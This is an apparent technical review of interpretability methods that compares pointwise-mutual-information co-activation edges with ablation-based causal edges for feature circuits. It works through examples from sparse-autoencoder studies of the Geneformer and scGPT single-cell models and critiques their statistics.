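# Co-activation statistics as evidence for information flow in neural feature circuits

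## Features, layers and circuit graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers look for features, which are internal variables that ideally correspond to something a person can name, and then try to work out which features affect which. The result is a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the influences between them.

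Researchers commonly decide where to draw an edge in one of two ways. They can count how often two features are active at the same time, and draw a co-activation edge if this happens more often than expected by chance. Or they can switch one feature off, run the rest of the network again, and draw a causal edge if the other feature changes. Counting takes far less compute. But researchers want to know whether information flows from the first feature to the second, meaning that the network computes the second partly from the first, and it isn't obvious that co-activation counts are evidence of this.

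### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (for text, words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

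$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats it as a communication channel that all the layers share, a view that goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2021): each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in.

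Each layer adds to a running sum, so whatever layer 0 adds is still part of the sum at layer 5 unless something in between cancels it. An early layer can therefore affect a late one without the layers between them relaying the effect. Because the layers run in order, effects only go forwards. Any edge between a feature in layer 0 and one in layer 5 must point towards layer 5, but we still have to determine whether there is an edge.

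### From neurons to features

Individual neurons would be the natural nodes for such a graph, but they are hard to interpret. Most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many different concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also note in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to say when one is "on". The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), networks appear to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in activation space. A space of 1,152 dimensions has room for only 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many thousands that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few are in use at any moment, they interfere very little.

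A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network used to recover these directions. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer, and it learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are the features. Each feature is a fixed direction with an activation at every token position, and that activation is zero at most positions.

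SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features small. A TopK SAE does it by a plain rule. It computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets all the others to zero, and rebuilds the vector from what is left. In the notation of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025):

$$\mathbf{z} = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

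Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activation vector, $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature activations, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) scaled the TopK design to GPT-4 activations. In their tests, TopK reconstructions degraded the language model's predictions less than reconstructions from other designs at equal sparsity and reconstruction error.

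The SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and its error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is a part of the network's computation that no feature accounts for. Some features also end up dead, meaning they never activate on any input, so they can't take part in either kind of edge.

### Feature circuits

A feature circuit is a directed graph in which each edge runs from a source feature in an earlier layer to a target feature in a later one. In language models, the graph usually explains one behaviour by connecting the input to the model's output through the features that causally affect that behaviour.

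Causal graphs over SAE features go back to *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), though Hanna and colleagues also credit work by Huben and colleagues. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and treated each feature activation and each SAE's error as a step in the model's computation. One test case was verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural noun is closer to the verb. In the circuit they found, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others respond to the boundary of the relative clause and carry that information to its end, where a final group of features raises the probability of the matching verb form.

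That circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but it recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance when the rest of the network was fixed at its average values. Feature circuits did better across the four agreement tasks, where fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance. Circuits of neurons needed around 1,500 nodes to explain half. Marks and colleagues concede that this comparison somewhat favors features, because the feature circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number.

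In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced SAEs with cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries that learn to predict the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They also froze the attention patterns, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear in their stand-in for the model and they can calculate it exactly. The resulting attribution graphs separate direct effects from those that pass through other features, but each graph holds for only one prompt and leaves out why attention moved information where it did.

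### Two single-cell models

Both kinds of edge also exist for two networks that don't process text, Geneformer and scGPT. These single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on gene-activity measurements from tens of millions of individual cells. Each input is one cell, and its genes are the tokens. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by expression, while scGPT receives each gene with its measured expression value.

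Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, built a feature atlas of both models by training a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream after each layer. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and used $k = 32$.

| | Geneformer (V2-316M) | scGPT (whole-human) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
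| Dimensions of the residual stream | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Active features per position ($k$) | 32 | 32 |
| Share of a layer's features active at a position | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Variance the SAEs reproduce, mean over layers | 81.7% | 90.2% |

So every gene in every cell has exactly 32 active features at each layer, and whenever one feature enters that set, another has to drop out. Nearly a fifth of the variance in Geneformer's residual stream lies outside the dictionary (last row), and a graph of features leaves out any influence that runs through that part.

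The atlas describes Geneformer's training objective as next-token prediction. This seems to be a mistake, since Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, loads it as a masked model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. The difference affects which paths are possible, because a position in a GPT-style text model can use information only from earlier positions, while any gene in a masked model can use information from any other gene in the cell.

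Kendiukhov named each feature by checking the 20 genes on which it was most active against five biological databases. Of Geneformer's features, 52.4% matched at least one known process or pathway, compared with 31.0% of scGPT's. Features in different layers mostly don't match. Of the 4,608 features at Geneformer's layer 0, only 114 have a close match at layer 1, judged by the similarity of their directions; ten have one at layer 8, and none from layer 12 on. Each dictionary comes from its own training run, so some of this mismatch may come from the SAEs rather than from Geneformer. Either way, showing how layer 0 relates to layer 5 requires edges between their features, not just a list of features for each layer.

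### Two features that fire together

In Geneformer, Kendiukhov labels feature F3717 at layer 0 "DNA repair" and a feature at layer 1 "DNA damage response". These labels are loose, since the atlas lists a layer-0 feature with the same number under cell cycle. If the two features were active together, at the same genes in the same cells, far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, that would raise the question of whether information flows from the first to the second.

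Layer 1 may compute the damage-response feature partly from the layer-0 feature, whose direction is present in the residual stream. But a dividing cell raises the expression of a set of genes at once, and each feature could be responding to those genes independently, with no path from one to the other. Such common input can make the features appear together just as often. Distinguishing the two cases requires an intervention. When Kendiukhov set the layer-0 feature to zero, the layer-1 feature's activation fell.

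### What each kind of edge costs

If the count reliably predicted the outcome of the intervention, it would save a lot of computing. A co-activation statistic needs only stored activations, which researchers already have from training the SAEs. For the atlas, Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells through Geneformer once and stored the residual stream at about 4 million gene positions per layer, 336 GB in all. To compare two layers, he encoded 500,000 positions with both layers' SAEs. Each position has 32 active features in each layer, so it adds to the tallies of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. The tallies cover all 4,608 × 4,608 possible pairs, about 21 million, and Geneformer doesn't have to run again. His statistic, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between how often a pair is active together and how often it would be if the two features were independent.

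Ablating a feature, or switching it off, takes a lot of computation because it can change everything downstream, so the network has to process each cell again from that layer on. Each pass measures the effect on every later target at once, so the computation grows with the number of source features, not the number of source-target pairs. Even so, Hanna and colleagues, writing about language models, call one-at-a-time ablation "expensive even for small models". In his circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov ablated 120 of Geneformer's features, 30 at each of four layers, in 200 cells each. This took 24,776 forward passes and 7.5 hours, and it covered about 0.15% of the live features. At that rate, ablating all the live features would take around 200 days.

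In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) later ablated all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough to test. The run took 17.7 hours because he used 20 cells per feature instead of 200, measured at three later layers instead of twelve, and stored the unablated passes for reuse. He estimates that it would have taken about 20 days without reusing those passes.

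Limited compute also affects which features get tested. The earlier study used the 120 source features with the richest biological annotation, because those make circuits readable. In the complete map of layer 5, 8 of the 20 features with the most causal edges had no annotation. The earlier selection rule would always have excluded these features, but a statistic that covers every pair includes them.

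Marks and colleagues estimate causal effects from gradients. The simplest version of their method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every feature's effect on one output. Hanna and colleagues rate such estimates as faster but lower in quality than actual ablations. In a map of feature-to-feature edges, each target feature is a separate output, so the number of backward passes grows with the number of targets.

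## What pointwise mutual information measures

The PMI of two features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of positions at which feature $i$ is active and $P(i,j)$ is the share at which both are. Independent features have a PMI of zero. Each extra point doubles the ratio, so a PMI of 3 means that two features coincide eight times as often as independence predicts. Features that coincide less often than predicted have a negative PMI.

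Suppose that, over 500,000 gene positions, a source feature is active at 4,000 and a target feature at 2,500. If the features were independent, they would both be active at about 4,000 × 2,500 / 500,000 = 20 positions. If they are both active at 400, the ratio of observed to expected positions is 20 and the PMI is $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$.

We get the same ratio by comparing how often the target is active when the source is active (10% of positions) with how often it is active overall (0.5%). A PMI of 4.32 is compatible with a fairly loose connection, because the target is off at 90% of the positions where the source is active, and 84% of the target's activity occurs without the source.

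Robert Fano defined the measure in 1961. Church and Hanks applied it to pairs of words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990). In 15 million words of newswire text, "nurses" followed "doctors" within a five-word window 30 times, and the pair scored 10.7. The word "a" came before "doctors" more often, 41 times, but that pair scored only 0.95 because "a" is common everywhere.

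### Mutual information, correlation and normalised PMI

Fano's name for the quantity was "mutual information", which now means something else. Two features that are each either on or off have four possible joint outcomes: both on, only the first on, only the second on, and both off. PMI, as researchers use it for co-activation edges, describes only the first outcome. Mutual information is the average of the same logarithm over all four, weighted by how often each occurs:

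$$I(i;j) = \sum_{a,b \,\in\, \{\text{on},\,\text{off}\}} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether the source is on tells us, on average, about whether the target is on. In the example, this is 0.0025 bits, about 5.5% of the 0.045 bits needed to specify the target's state at a position. The PMI is high because the features coincide far more often than they would if they were independent, but they still coincide rarely, so the mutual information is low.

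Correlation also depends on all four outcomes, and is 0.12 for the example pair on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers can compute it from the activation values themselves, while PMI treats barely active and strongly active features the same. A source that changes how strongly a target activates, but not whether it activates, therefore does not affect the PMI.

Normalised PMI divides PMI by $-\log_2 P(i,j)$, so it ranges from −1 for features that are never active together to 1 for features that are only ever active together. Independent features score 0, and the example pair scores 0.42.

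The table compares that pair with a much rarer one, in which each feature is active at 50 positions and they coincide exactly once.

| | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with source active | 4,000 | 50 |
| Positions with target active | 2,500 | 50 |
| Positions with both active | 400 | 1 |
| Expected if independent | 20 | 0.005 |
| PMI | 4.32 | 7.64 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.42 | 0.40 |
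| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |

PMI ranks the pair of features that co-activated once above the pair that co-activated 400 times. Normalised PMI gives the two pairs almost equal scores, while correlation and mutual information rank the more frequent pair much higher.

### Why rare features score higher

Two features can't be active together more often than the rarer one is active at all, so $P(i,j)$ is at most the smaller of $P(i)$ and $P(j)$. Putting that into the definition gives PMI a ceiling:

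$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{\min\big(P(i),P(j)\big)}{P(i)\,P(j)} \;=\; \log_2 \frac{1}{\max\big(P(i),P(j)\big)}$$

The more common feature in a pair determines the pair's maximum PMI. Two features that are only ever active together have a PMI of 6.64 if they are active at one position in 100, and 13.29 if at one in 10,000. The association is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from frequency. A PMI near zero means roughly the same thing for any pair, but a high PMI is hard to interpret without knowing how often each feature is active.

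The scores of rare pairs are also based on very little evidence. If the rare pair in the table coincided twice instead of once, its PMI would rise by a full point, to 8.64. If it never coincided, its PMI would be minus infinity. One more coincidence in the common pair would add less than 0.004 to its PMI. Church and Hanks found the measure "unstable when the counts are very small" and left out any pair of words seen together five times or fewer. Even among the pairs they kept, "doctors" and "dentists", seen together 8 times, scored higher (11.3) than "doctors" and "nurses", seen together 30 times (10.7).

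Role and Nadif concluded in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* that normalising PMI only slightly reduces its bias towards rare pairs. They ranked 70,922 pairs of words from the French Wikipedia by PMI and by normalised PMI, and the two rankings were nearly the same. For example, both measures rank "basidiomycota" and "champignon" (a division of fungi, and the French for mushroom) above "chanson" and "single", a pair about nine times as frequent. The PMI scores are 13.66 and 10.61, and the normalised scores are 0.92 and 0.91. A variant that squares the joint probability reverses the order. But stronger corrections of this kind also change which relationships rank highest. For "football", PMI ranks "midfielder" first, and a variant that cubes the joint probability ranks "league" first.

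### Where the direction comes from

PMI is symmetric, so swapping $i$ and $j$ in the definition doesn't change its value. If a layer-0 feature and a layer-5 feature have a PMI of 6, it is 6 in either order. PMI therefore can't determine the direction of an arrow between them. In a cross-layer graph, that direction comes from the order of the layers.

Church and Hanks also inferred direction from order, but they measured the order by counting how often one word came before another. In 44 million words, "doctors" preceded "nurses" 99 times and followed it 10 times. This difference was informative because the words could appear in either order. Layers have a fixed order, so the arrow on a co-activation edge adds no information beyond the layer numbers. Kendiukhov acknowledges this limit in his circuit-tracing study, writing that co-activation statistics can't determine the direction or magnitude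 of information flow.

### Co-activation within a layer

Computing pointwise mutual information requires a rule for when a feature counts as active. In the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT, Kendiukhov counts a feature as active at a position if its score is among the 32 highest there, the same rule the TopK SAE uses. Activity therefore depends on how a feature ranks against the others at that position. A feature ranked 33rd counts as inactive, even if its score is higher than at another position where it was in the top 32.

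For the graphs within each layer of Geneformer, he computed PMI for all pairs of live features over 4,056,351 positions and kept the pairs whose PMI exceeded a permutation threshold at $p < 0.001$. A permutation test shuffles the data to remove any real association between features, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this to see how large the statistic gets by chance. At this threshold, about one unrelated pair in a thousand should pass.

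Layer 0 has 446,324 edges, or 4.2% of its roughly 10.6 million pairs, while chance alone would produce about 10,600. The number of edges mostly falls with depth, to 327,895 at layer 16. Shuffled data would therefore not reproduce the co-activation within a layer. The co-activation counts are also large enough to trust for most pairs, since two features of average frequency would both be active at about 196 positions even if they were independent.

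Kendiukhov next grouped the features with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for communities with many edges inside them and few between them. It found 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers, with 6 to 12 per layer. The modules in each layer contain 96.0–99.5% of that layer's live features. The six modules at layer 0 correspond to broad programmes such as metabolism, translation and the cell cycle.

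He used these modules to ask whether features without any biological annotation are just noise. In the four layers he checked, 95–98.5% of them belonged to a module that also contained annotated features. But he warns that this co-membership "may be nearly unavoidable" because so few modules cover nearly all the features. The module sizes at layer 0 support his warning. The average module there has about 760 features, and 58.6% of the layer's features are annotated, so a module with no annotated features would be extremely unlikely. He adds that features may co-activate because they share statistical properties rather than biology, and that he didn't check the result with perturbations.

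### Information highways between layers

Kendiukhov built cross-layer graphs for layers 0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17, using 500,000 positions for each graph. He calls a source feature an "information highway" if it has a PMI above 3 with at least one target.

The tallies count two features as co-active only when both are active at the same position. Attention allows a source feature active at one gene to affect a target feature at another gene in the same cell, but this does not add to the pair's count.

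| Layers | Highways | Share, as published | Share of all live source features | Mean maximum PMI | Highest PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,530 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 6.61 | 11.10 |
| 5 to 11 | 4,401 | 97.4% | 96.2% | 6.63 | 10.87 |
| 11 to 17 | 4,544 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 6.79 | 10.66 |

The published shares exclude source features with no recorded dependency, of which there are between 4 and 58 per layer pair. The shares in the fourth column are slightly lower because they are divided by all live features. The mean maximum PMI is each source's highest PMI with any target, averaged over sources.

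Kendiukhov concludes from these figures that functional connectivity is pervasive, even though the features of different layers point in almost entirely different directions. He also suggests that information flow increases towards the output, because the last pair of layers has the highest share of highways. The evidence for this is weak, because the share falls before it rises, and the first and last layer pairs differ by only half a percentage point when the share is measured as a proportion of live features.

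### What one edge above 3 can show

The average Geneformer feature is active at 32/4,608 = 0.69% of positions, or about 3,472 out of 500,000. If two average features were independent, they would both be active at about 24 positions. A PMI of 3 requires about 193, which is still only 5.6% of each feature's active positions. A source can therefore qualify as a highway because of a target that is inactive at 94% of the positions where the source is active.

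The cutoff of 3 is the same number that Church and Hanks offered as "a very rough rule of thumb" for interesting pairs of words, though the atlas gives no reason for choosing it. The scores aren't quite comparable, because Church and Hanks counted a pair whenever the second word fell anywhere in the window. This adds 2 to every score, so their 3 corresponds to a 1 in the atlas. The atlas's test is therefore stricter for any single pair, but a source feature needs to pass it with only one of some 4,600 targets.

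It turns out to be hard for a source to fail all of them. Take the positions where a given layer-0 feature is active. At each one, 32 layer-5 features must also be active, because the layer-5 SAE always keeps 32. Adding up $P(j \mid i)$, the share of the source's positions at which target $j$ is active, therefore gives 32 for every source:

$$\sum_j P(j \mid i) = 32, \qquad \sum_j P(j) = 32$$

If a source has no edge above 3, then $P(j \mid i)$ is at most $8P(j)$ for every target. The overall frequencies of the targets that appear at the source's positions must then add up to at least 32/8 = 4, an eighth of all activity in the layer. If those targets have average frequency, there must be at least 576 of them. A source is therefore a highway whenever the layer-5 features that appear at its positions have overall frequencies that add up to less than 4.

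Most features probably meet that condition simply because an SAE feature worth naming is active on particular genes or in particular cells. For those same genes in those same cells, some layer-5 features will be much more active than usual, whether or not layer 5 computes them from the layer-0 feature, since common input would have the same effect. The highway figures show that layer-0 features are selectively active at positions that layer 5 also represents distinctively. This is a real regularity in the network, but a much weaker one than the word "highway" suggests. The atlas counts it as meeting a success criterion for cross-layer tracking, with a target of at least 50%.

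### Chance coincidences

Sampling noise can't explain an edge between two features of average frequency. If the positions were independent draws, the count for a pair expected to coincide 24 times would typically vary by about 5 either way, and a count of 193 is far outside that range.

Rare features, however, can get a high PMI by chance. In a sample of 500,000 positions, a single co-activation gives a PMI above 3 whenever the product of the two features' activation counts is less than 62,500. For a source active at 100 positions, one co-activation is enough with any target active at fewer than 625. Suppose layer 5 had 500 such targets, active at 300 positions each on average. The source would co-activate with them about 30 times by chance, and nearly all of these co-activations would create an edge. Even a source of average frequency needs only one co-activation with a target active at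 17 positions or fewer, and with ten targets active at 17 positions each, it would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one.

The permutation threshold that Kendiukhov used within layers would have removed most such edges, but he reports no such threshold for the cross-layer graphs, and no minimum number of coincidences. He also doesn't report how often individual features are active, so we can't tell how many highways depend on a handful of positions. A fair number of features do seem to be rarely active. His later map of layer 5 covered the 4,065 features that were active often enough to test, leaving out about 500 of the layer's 4,576 live features.

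The data also contain fewer independent observations than positions. Each cell contributes about 2,000 positions, so 500,000 positions come from roughly 250 cells. Two rare features that are active mainly in the same one or two unusual cells could coincide many times, and a shuffle that ignored which cell each position came from would make this look highly significant.

### How close the scores come to the ceiling

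A mean maximum PMI of 6.61 to 6.79 is well above 3 and within about half a point of the typical ceiling. The average feature is active at 0.69% of positions, or 32 of 4,608, which gives a ceiling of $\log_2(4{,}608/32) = \log_2 144 \approx 7.2$. For a source of average frequency, a PMI of 6.61 means that the source is active at about 68% of the positions where its best target is active.

Two features can have a high PMI even if one is usually active without the other. For example, if a target is active at only ten positions and shares seven of them with an average source, their PMI is 6.66, even though the source is active at another 3,465 positions without the target. Two features that were active at nearly the same positions would get a similar score. The mean maximum doesn't show which case is more common. Because each value it averages is the highest of about 4,600, it is also weak evidence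 of how strongly a source is connected to its targets in general.

Because of the ceiling, the features in the highest-PMI links must be rare. The highest PMI in the atlas, 11.10, links a layer-0 feature for protein processing in the endoplasmic reticulum to an unlabelled feature at layer 5. A PMI that high is only possible if neither feature is active at more than 227 of the 500,000 positions, about a fifteenth of the average. Kendiukhov also highlights a link from mTORC1 regulation to autophagy, with a PMI of 9.55, because it matches a well-known signalling pathway. Neither of those features can be active at more than 667 positions. These links may still be biologically meaningful, but sorting by PMI would put links between rare features at the top even if more common features had equally close relationships.

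The ceiling also complicates the comparison with scGPT. For that model, Kendiukhov used all 3.56 million positions and found that what he calls downstream connectivity falls from 95.7% between layers 0 and 4 to 62.9% between layers 8 and 11. He takes this as a sign that scGPT concentrates information towards its later layers, while Geneformer doesn't. scGPT's average feature is active at 1.6% of positions, which puts the typical ceiling at 6. Two average features must therefore share 12.5% of their active positions to reach a PMI of 3, over twice the overlap that Geneformer's features need. The scGPT analysis also used seven times as many positions, so fewer pairs can reach that PMI by being active together at a single position. These conditions are the same at all of scGPT's layers, so they don't explain the decline within the model, but they could account for part of the gap between the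 two models.

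## What an ablation edge measures

An ablation edge measures what changes when a researcher interferes with a network's run, whereas PMI describes the network's normal activity. Kendiukhov calls his version of this method causal circuit tracing.

### Removing one feature

For each cell, Kendiukhov first runs Geneformer without changing anything and stores the residual stream after every layer. He then encodes the source layer's activations with that layer's SAE, sets the source feature $f$ to zero, and decodes both the original feature activations $\mathbf{z}$ and the altered ones $\mathbf{z}'$. He adds the difference between the two decoded vectors to the residual stream:

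$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}' - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} = -z_f\,\mathbf{w}_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{w}_f$ is its direction. Everything else cancels, so this step subtracts one feature and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the stream. Passing on the reconstruction itself would have removed nearly a fifth of the variance in Geneformer's activations along with the feature, and we couldn't tell which loss caused a later change.

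Next, he runs the remaining layers on the altered stream. At each later layer, he encodes both the clean and the ablated activations with that layer's SAE. The change in target feature $j$, written $\Delta_j$, is its ablated activation minus its clean activation. He repeats this for 200 cells.

The ablation applies wherever the source is active in the cell, so unlike a PMI count, an ablation edge can connect features at different genes. Kendiukhov doesn't specify how he combines the changes at a cell's roughly 2,000 positions into one number per cell.

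### The edge rule

For each source and target, Kendiukhov computes an effect size, Cohen's $d$, from the changes:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_j}{s_j}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_j$ is the mean change over cells and $s_j$ is a standard deviation. He also computes the consistency, which is the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as the mean. A pair counts as an edge if $|d|$ is above 0.5 and the consistency is above 70%. He describes these thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

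The two conditions overlap a lot. If the changes follow a normal distribution and $s_j$ is their standard deviation, a $d$ of 0.5 implies that 69% of cells change in the same direction. The consistency rule therefore matters mainly when the changes are skewed, for example when a few cells with large changes produce most of the mean.

It also excludes targets that are active in only a few cells. If a target is off both before and after the ablation, its change is zero, which doesn't match the sign of the mean. A target that is off in half of the cells therefore can't reach 70%, however much it depends on the source in the other half. PMI, by contrast, tends to give its highest scores to rare features.

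The published graph has 52,116 edges from 120 source features to 26,338 different targets, 31.9% of Geneformer's live features. The mean $|d|$ is 1.05 and the median is 0.92.

In 80.1% of the edges, $d$ is negative, meaning that the target's activation falls when the source is removed. The source was therefore raising the target's activation, so "supporting edge" is a better name than Kendiukhov's "inhibitory", which normally describes a source that lowers its target's activation. One example is the edge from DNA repair at layer 0 to DNA damage response at layer 1, which has a $d$ of −1.87. In the other 19.9%, which Kendiukhov calls "excitatory", removing the source raises the target's activation, so these are suppressing edges.

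Kendiukhov takes the large share of supporting edges to mean that features mostly encode necessary information. A negative $d$ supports a weaker claim, because it doesn't measure how much of its activation the target lost.

### Regular changes and large changes

Cohen's $d$ usually divides the difference between two groups' means by the spread of values within the groups. Kendiukhov calls his divisor a pooled standard deviation, which would fit this definition. But his procedure only accumulates the mean and variance of the changes, so the divisor appears to be the spread of the changes from cell to cell. In that case, $d$ measures how consistent a change is across cells, regardless of its size.

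Suppose a target has an average activation of 10. If an ablation lowers it by 0.01 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.005, then $d$ is −2. Only 4.3% of edges in the graph have $|d|$ above 2, so this would be among the stronger ones, even though the target has lost only a thousandth of its activation. Now suppose another ablation switches the target off in 15% of cells and has no effect in the rest. The mean change is −1.5, but $d$ is only about −0.42, and the pair doesn't count as an edge.

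Values of $d$ are harder to compare across different sets of cells. Kendiukhov traced Geneformer with the same SAEs on 200 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and on 200 cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human tissues. The mean $|d|$ was 0.98 for K562 and 0.72 for Tabula Sapiens. For one edge between two DNA damage features, $d$ went from −3.84 in K562 to −1.30 in Tabula Sapiens. He attributes the smaller values to weaker effects in cell types for which the source features are less salient. That may be right, but the Tabula Sapiens sample contains 88 cell types, and this mix would probably make the changes more variable, which would lower $|d|$ even if the average change were the same. Reporting the mean change next to $d$, as a share of the target's clean activation, would distinguish the two explanations.

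### A probable cap on the published edges

Kendiukhov describes his graph as the union of all significant edges, but the counts he reports for the separate source layers add up to 164,872, over three times the graph's total of 52,116. He reports 73,769 edges from layer 0, 41,684 from layer 5, 30,981 from layer 11 and 18,438 from layer 15.

The most likely explanation is that the graph keeps at most 50 edges for each source feature at each later layer. He doesn't mention such a cap, but it would fit the totals of all four of his experiments:

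| Model, cells and SAEs | Combinations of source and later layer | Maximum with a cap of 50 | Published edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 cells, K562 SAEs | 1,110 | 55,500 | 52,116 |
| Geneformer, K562 cells, multi-tissue SAEs | 180 | 9,000 | 8,298 |
| Geneformer, Tabula Sapiens cells, multi-tissue SAEs | 180 | 9,000 | 5,098 |
| scGPT, Tabula Sapiens cells | 630 | 31,500 | 31,380 |

No total exceeds its maximum, and three of the four are within 8% of it. The fourth comes from the experiment with the fewest edges per source, where many sources would not have 50 edges to keep. Other figures in the study must come from the uncapped results. For example, the layer-0 sources have over 200 edges each at several of the later layers, and one has 8,028 in all.

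If the cap keeps the edges with the largest $|d|$, the mean of 1.05 and the 80.1% share of supporting edges describe only the strongest third of the edges that passed the thresholds. The rest would be weaker on average and could have a different balance of supporting and suppressing edges.

### The complete map of layer 5

Kendiukhov kept the same thresholds for his later map of layer 5, which isn't limited to well-annotated sources. The map covers the 4,065 features active at 0.1% or more of positions, with 20 cells per feature and targets at layers 6, 11 and 17.

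| Target layer | Edges | Edges per source | Share of all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 694,646 | 171 | 3.7% |
| 11 | 443,381 | 109 | 2.4% |
| 17 | 255,823 | 63 | 1.4% |
| All three | 1,393,850 | 343 | 2.5% |

There are about 18.7 million possible pairs per layer (4,065 sources times 4,608 targets). Eight sources have no edges, half have 284 or fewer, and 72 have over 1,000. The most connected source has 2,138.

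Kendiukhov calls the complete map a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 edges he had obtained from 30 features, but those edges came from 120 features at four layers, apparently with a cap. The 30 sources he had already traced at layer 5 averaged 1,389 edges over 12 later layers, or 116 per layer, while the complete map averages 114 per layer. The complete map covers far more sources, but they are not more densely connected than the annotated ones.

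### How many edges could be noise

With only 20 cells, a pair can pass the threshold through the choice of cells alone. If $d$ is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, multiplying it by the square root of the number of cells gives the usual $t$ statistic:

$$t = d\sqrt{n} = 0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.24$$

For 20 cells, the threshold of $|d| = 0.5$ corresponds to a two-sided $p$ of about 0.04, with no correction for testing about 56 million pairs. If every pair had a true mean change of zero and normally distributed variation between cells, about 4% of pairs would exceed the threshold, and the consistency rule would reject roughly half of those, leaving about 2%. The map has edges at 3.7%, 2.4% and 1.4% of pairs, so the number of edges alone is not evidence that most of them are real.

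But it isn't evidence that most edges are noise either. Geneformer is deterministic, so if a source has no effect on a target, the target's activation change is exactly zero in every cell. Noise edges can only come from pairs whose changes vary around zero from cell to cell. Many targets are probably off in most of the 20 cells, and those can't pass the consistency rule. Both points would lower the expected number of noise edges, perhaps by a lot. The activation changes may also be far from normally distributed, which could raise or lower the number.

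The 200-cell results are more informative because a $d$ of 0.5 there corresponds to a $t$ of about 7, so sampling noise should produce almost no edges. The 30 annotated layer-5 sources averaged 191 edges each at layer 6 and 62 at layer 17, compared with 171 and 63 in the 20-cell map. If most edges in the 20-cell map were noise, we would expect clearly more edges per source with 20 cells than with 200. Noise could still make up most of that map if the annotated sources have more real edges than other features do. Kendiukhov could settle this by rerunning a random sample of the 4,065 sources on different cells and counting how many edges reappear.

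In the meantime, a single edge near the threshold is weak evidence when it comes from 20 cells.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Single-feature ablation can also miss real influence, so the absence of an edge doesn't rule out information flow. Suppose two features each carry enough information to keep a target active. Removing either one alone has no effect because the other keeps the target active. Neither feature then gets an edge, even though the network computes the target from both. Later layers might also compensate for the ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

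Researchers can look for such backups by ablating features together. In an earlier experiment with 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, ablating both features typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov then tested eight triplets, using 200 cells and targets at layer 17. For the seven triplets from a single pathway, the average ratio was 0.59. He concludes that Geneformer is massively redundant, and that the redundancy increases as more features are removed.

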